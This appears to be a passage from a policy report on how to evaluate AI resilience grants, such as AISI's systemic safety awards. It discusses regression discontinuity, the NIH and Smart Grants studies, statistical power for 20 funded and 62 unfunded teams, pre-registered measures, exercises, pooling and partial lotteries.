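The harms that resilience work is meant to prevent may be rare, which makes a reduction hard to detect. Suppose AI-assisted attacks shut down one hospital in 100 each year, and a new defence would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 hospitals with the defence and another 4,700 without it for a year. A £200,000 grant could not pay for such a study, and no amount of funding would make one possible for pandemics or power grid collapses.

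A twelve-month grant also ends long before most of its effects appear. A team may spend a year developing a procedure for investigating AI accidents, six months getting it published and another year persuading a regulator to try it. Ordinary research evaluations cover much longer periods. For example, the best-known American study of health grants counts publications over five years.

Several funders may also claim the same success. If SecureBio speeds up its detection of new germs, both Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation can truthfully report that they supported the improvement, so adding their reports together would count it twice. Dividing the credit in proportion to grant size could also mislead, because one donor may have paid for the equipment and the other for the staff needed to use it.

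A further problem is that AI models change during a project. Suppose 30% of a company's staff fall for a fake email written by AI. After training, the company tests them with emails from a newer model, and 30% fall for those too. The training may look useless even if it worked, because the newer emails could be convincing enough to fool 45% of untrained staff. A model's developer could also add a safeguard halfway through a project, and the research team might take credit for a fall in misuse that it didn't cause.

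### Comparing winners with those who narrowly missed

Funders cannot measure a grant's effect by comparing winners with the other applicants. Reviewers try to pick the best applicants, who would probably have outperformed the rest even without the money.

Economists get around this with a method called regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off for funding. Suppose a panel scores proposals out of 100 and funds those with at least 70. A team with 71 points is unlikely to be much better than one with 69, and a different reviewer might have reversed their order. If results jump sharply at 70 points, the grant is the most likely reason. The method requires the scores, a clear cut-off and plenty of applicants on both sides of it.

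*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied this idea to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It used records of all applications for the agency's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000, including unsuccessful ones. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that similar researchers without the grant published about 14 papers in that time.

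In an earlier version of the paper, Jacob and Lefgren also looked at NIH fellowships for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. The fellowships also led to about one additional publication, but for these researchers that was an increase of about 20%.

One explanation given in the study is that researchers who miss one grant find another. If so, the study compares an NIH grant with the next best source of money, and research funding as a whole may have a much larger effect than 7%. A team that wants to study how judges use AI may have far fewer other places to apply than a cancer researcher, so a grant could make more difference in a neglected field like resilience. Nobody has tested this with AISI's applicants. Publication counts also don't measure how much the research helps people, since one more paper might save many lives or none.

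Innovate UK's Smart Grants help small and medium-sized companies develop new products. The programme committed £531 million to 1,688 projects between 2019–20 and 2024–25. Innovate UK hired Ipsos UK, Technopolis and George Barrett to evaluate it. *Smart Grants Programme Final Impact Evaluation* (Barrett, 2026) goes beyond counting papers by comparing funded companies with rejected ones that had scored highly, and early winners with companies that won later.

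They compared how much each group changed over time. If funded companies' sales rose from £100,000 to £130,000 while sales at similar rejected companies rose from £100,000 to £120,000, the estimated effect of the grant would be £10,000, not £30,000. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as a better location. It still assumes that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the grant, which may be wrong if reviewers were good at spotting companies that were about to grow quickly.

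The evaluators estimated that a grant raised annual sales by 6% on average. Funded companies raised £3.6 billion from investors after their awards, but the evaluators concluded that only £298 million to £358 million of this, or 8–10%, depended on the grants.

Even this evaluation has weak points. The main report says that annual spending on research and development rose by 7% and the number of research jobs by 5%, but the technical annex from UKRI (2026) gives 5.4% for spending and 7.1% for jobs, so one of the documents has apparently swapped them. Companies that had closed were also harder to survey. These made up 35% of funded applicants and 31% of rejected ones, so the answers from 399 funded and 418 rejected companies may make both groups look more successful than they were. The estimates for sales and investment don't depend on who answered the survey, because they come from official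 statistics and a database of investments.

AISI could use the same method but would lack comparable data. The government already records sales and jobs for almost every British company, but no national dataset records how often doctors catch a chatbot's mistakes. Business growth would also be the wrong measure for most systemic safety projects. For example, Newton's Tree could use its clinical grant to develop a product that sells well even though doctors rely on it too much.

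### What 20 winners and 62 losers could show

The shortlisted applicants that AISI did not fund are a possible comparison group for its systemic grants. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports 82 shortlisted applications, which leaves 62 unfunded. In 2027, AISI could ask all 82 teams whether any organisation outside the team had used their work on the problem, and count each "yes" as a success.

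Assume that half of each group would succeed without a grant, and that one team's success does not affect another's. Luck alone would still produce some gap between the groups. The standard error describes the typical size of that gap:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 62) = √(0.0125 + 0.0040) = 0.129, or about 13 percentage points.

Researchers usually accept a gap as evidence of a real effect only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, because luck produces one that large in either direction only about 5% of the time. In this case that means 25 points. But a grant with a true effect of exactly 25 points would pass the test only about half the time, since luck would push the observed gap below the line as often as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

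(1.96 + 0.84) × 12.9 = 36 points.

The grants would therefore have to raise the success rate from 50% to about 86%, or from 10 teams in 20 to 17. A more exact formula, which allows for the smaller role of luck when almost every funded team succeeds, gives about 84%. If the true effect were 20 percentage points, which would be impressive for a small grant, the study would have about a one in three chance of detecting it. A finding of "no significant effect" would then be a poor reason to close the programme.

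The calculation also assumes that the two groups were equally promising, which is unlikely. The panel and AISI were trying to choose the best projects, so some of any gap would reflect their judgement. AISI could reduce this problem by comparing only borderline cases, provided it kept the panel's scores and mostly followed them. But that would leave even fewer teams:

| Comparison | Standard error | True effect needed for an 80% chance of detection |
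|---|---|---|
| 10 borderline winners, 10 borderline losers | 22 points | 63 points |
| AISI's 20 winners, 62 losers | 13 points | 36 points |
| Five programmes of that size | 6 points | 16 points |
| Thirteen programmes of that size | 4 points | 10 points |

The increase required in the first row is impossible, because if half the teams would succeed without a grant, even a grant that guaranteed success could raise the success rate by only 50 percentage points.

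A survey of the unsuccessful applicants could still answer a simpler question: whether the 62 teams carried out the same projects with other money. If 50 of them did, AISI's grants probably changed little except who paid, but if only five did, most of the funded work would probably not have happened without AISI. Since this involves only one group, 62 answers would give a fairly good estimate, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way if the teams are treated as a sample of future applicants. AISI would also have to ask about smaller or later versions of the projects, because a team that did half the work two years later did not fully replace the grant.

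### Better evidence from future grants

Funders could require each team to say before it starts how it will measure whether its work is used. A team developing a way to investigate AI accidents might aim for three hospitals to use it on a real incident within 18 months of the end of the grant. This would stop the team and the funder from choosing the most flattering measure after seeing the results. SecureBio's target of results within three days is a good example of a measure set in advance, though it doesn't measure use. For exploratory work, a fair target might be a decision about whether to continue, so finding that an approach doesn't work would count as a useful result.

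Researchers can use exercises to test a defence before a disaster happens. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether training helps doctors catch mistakes in letters drafted by AI. Before the training, researchers hide an error in each of 100 letters, and the doctors catch 40. After the training, they catch 70 in a similar set. At a second hospital, where nobody has had the training, the number rises from 40 to 50 because the doctors have become more familiar with the software. Subtracting that rise of 10 from the first hospital's rise of 30 gives the best estimate of the training's effect, which is 20 more errors caught per 100 letters.

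To allow for changes in AI, the researchers could use two sets of letters in the second test. Letters from the original model would show whether the doctors have improved, and letters from the newest model would show whether the training still works. The same approach would suit tests involving fake evidence in court or emails that try to steal passwords. But an exercise probably overstates how well a defence works, because people who know they are taking part pay more attention than they would at the end of a long shift.

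Evaluating programmes together would deal with the small numbers. The National Audit Office describes evaluations in which research councils assess a whole subject instead of a single scheme. One covered £413 million of spending on industrial biotechnology over about 12 years. The councils do not do this consistently, so they may miss lessons from small grants. AISI and CIFAR could agree on a few questions and ask every successful and shortlisted team to answer them two years after the funding decision. They would need to choose the questions carefully, because an average across a training course, a software tool and a theory of decision-making might not describe any of them.

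A partial lottery would make the comparison fairer. A panel could fund the few proposals it considers outstanding, reject the weak ones and draw the remaining winners at random from those it cannot rank. On average, the winners and losers of the draw would be equally good. AISI had reserved the right to use random selection, but only in drawing up the shortlist, which would have been much less informative. Only about a quarter of shortlisted teams received a grant, so if a grant raised a team's chance of success by 40 percentage points, a place on the shortlist would raise it by only about 10.

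A lottery doesn't solve the problem of small samples, however. If AISI had drawn 10 winners from 40 similar proposals, the true effect of a grant would have had to be about 51 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Lotteries therefore work best combined with pooling, with several funders using the same rules over several years. A draw could also produce six projects on the same subject, though the funder could prevent this by holding a separate draw for each subject.

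The Metascience Unit, which UKRI and the British government's science department set up in 2024, tests ways of funding research and could help with this. It is testing whether UKRI can reject weak applications before they go to reviewers. It also planned to evaluate the selection process for a set of AI fellowships, in which each applicant reviewed about eight others, according to UKRI (2025). These experiments study how funders choose projects and don't measure whether the projects reduce harm. But the unit has experience running trials within grant competitions, which a funder has to build into the rules before it chooses the winners.
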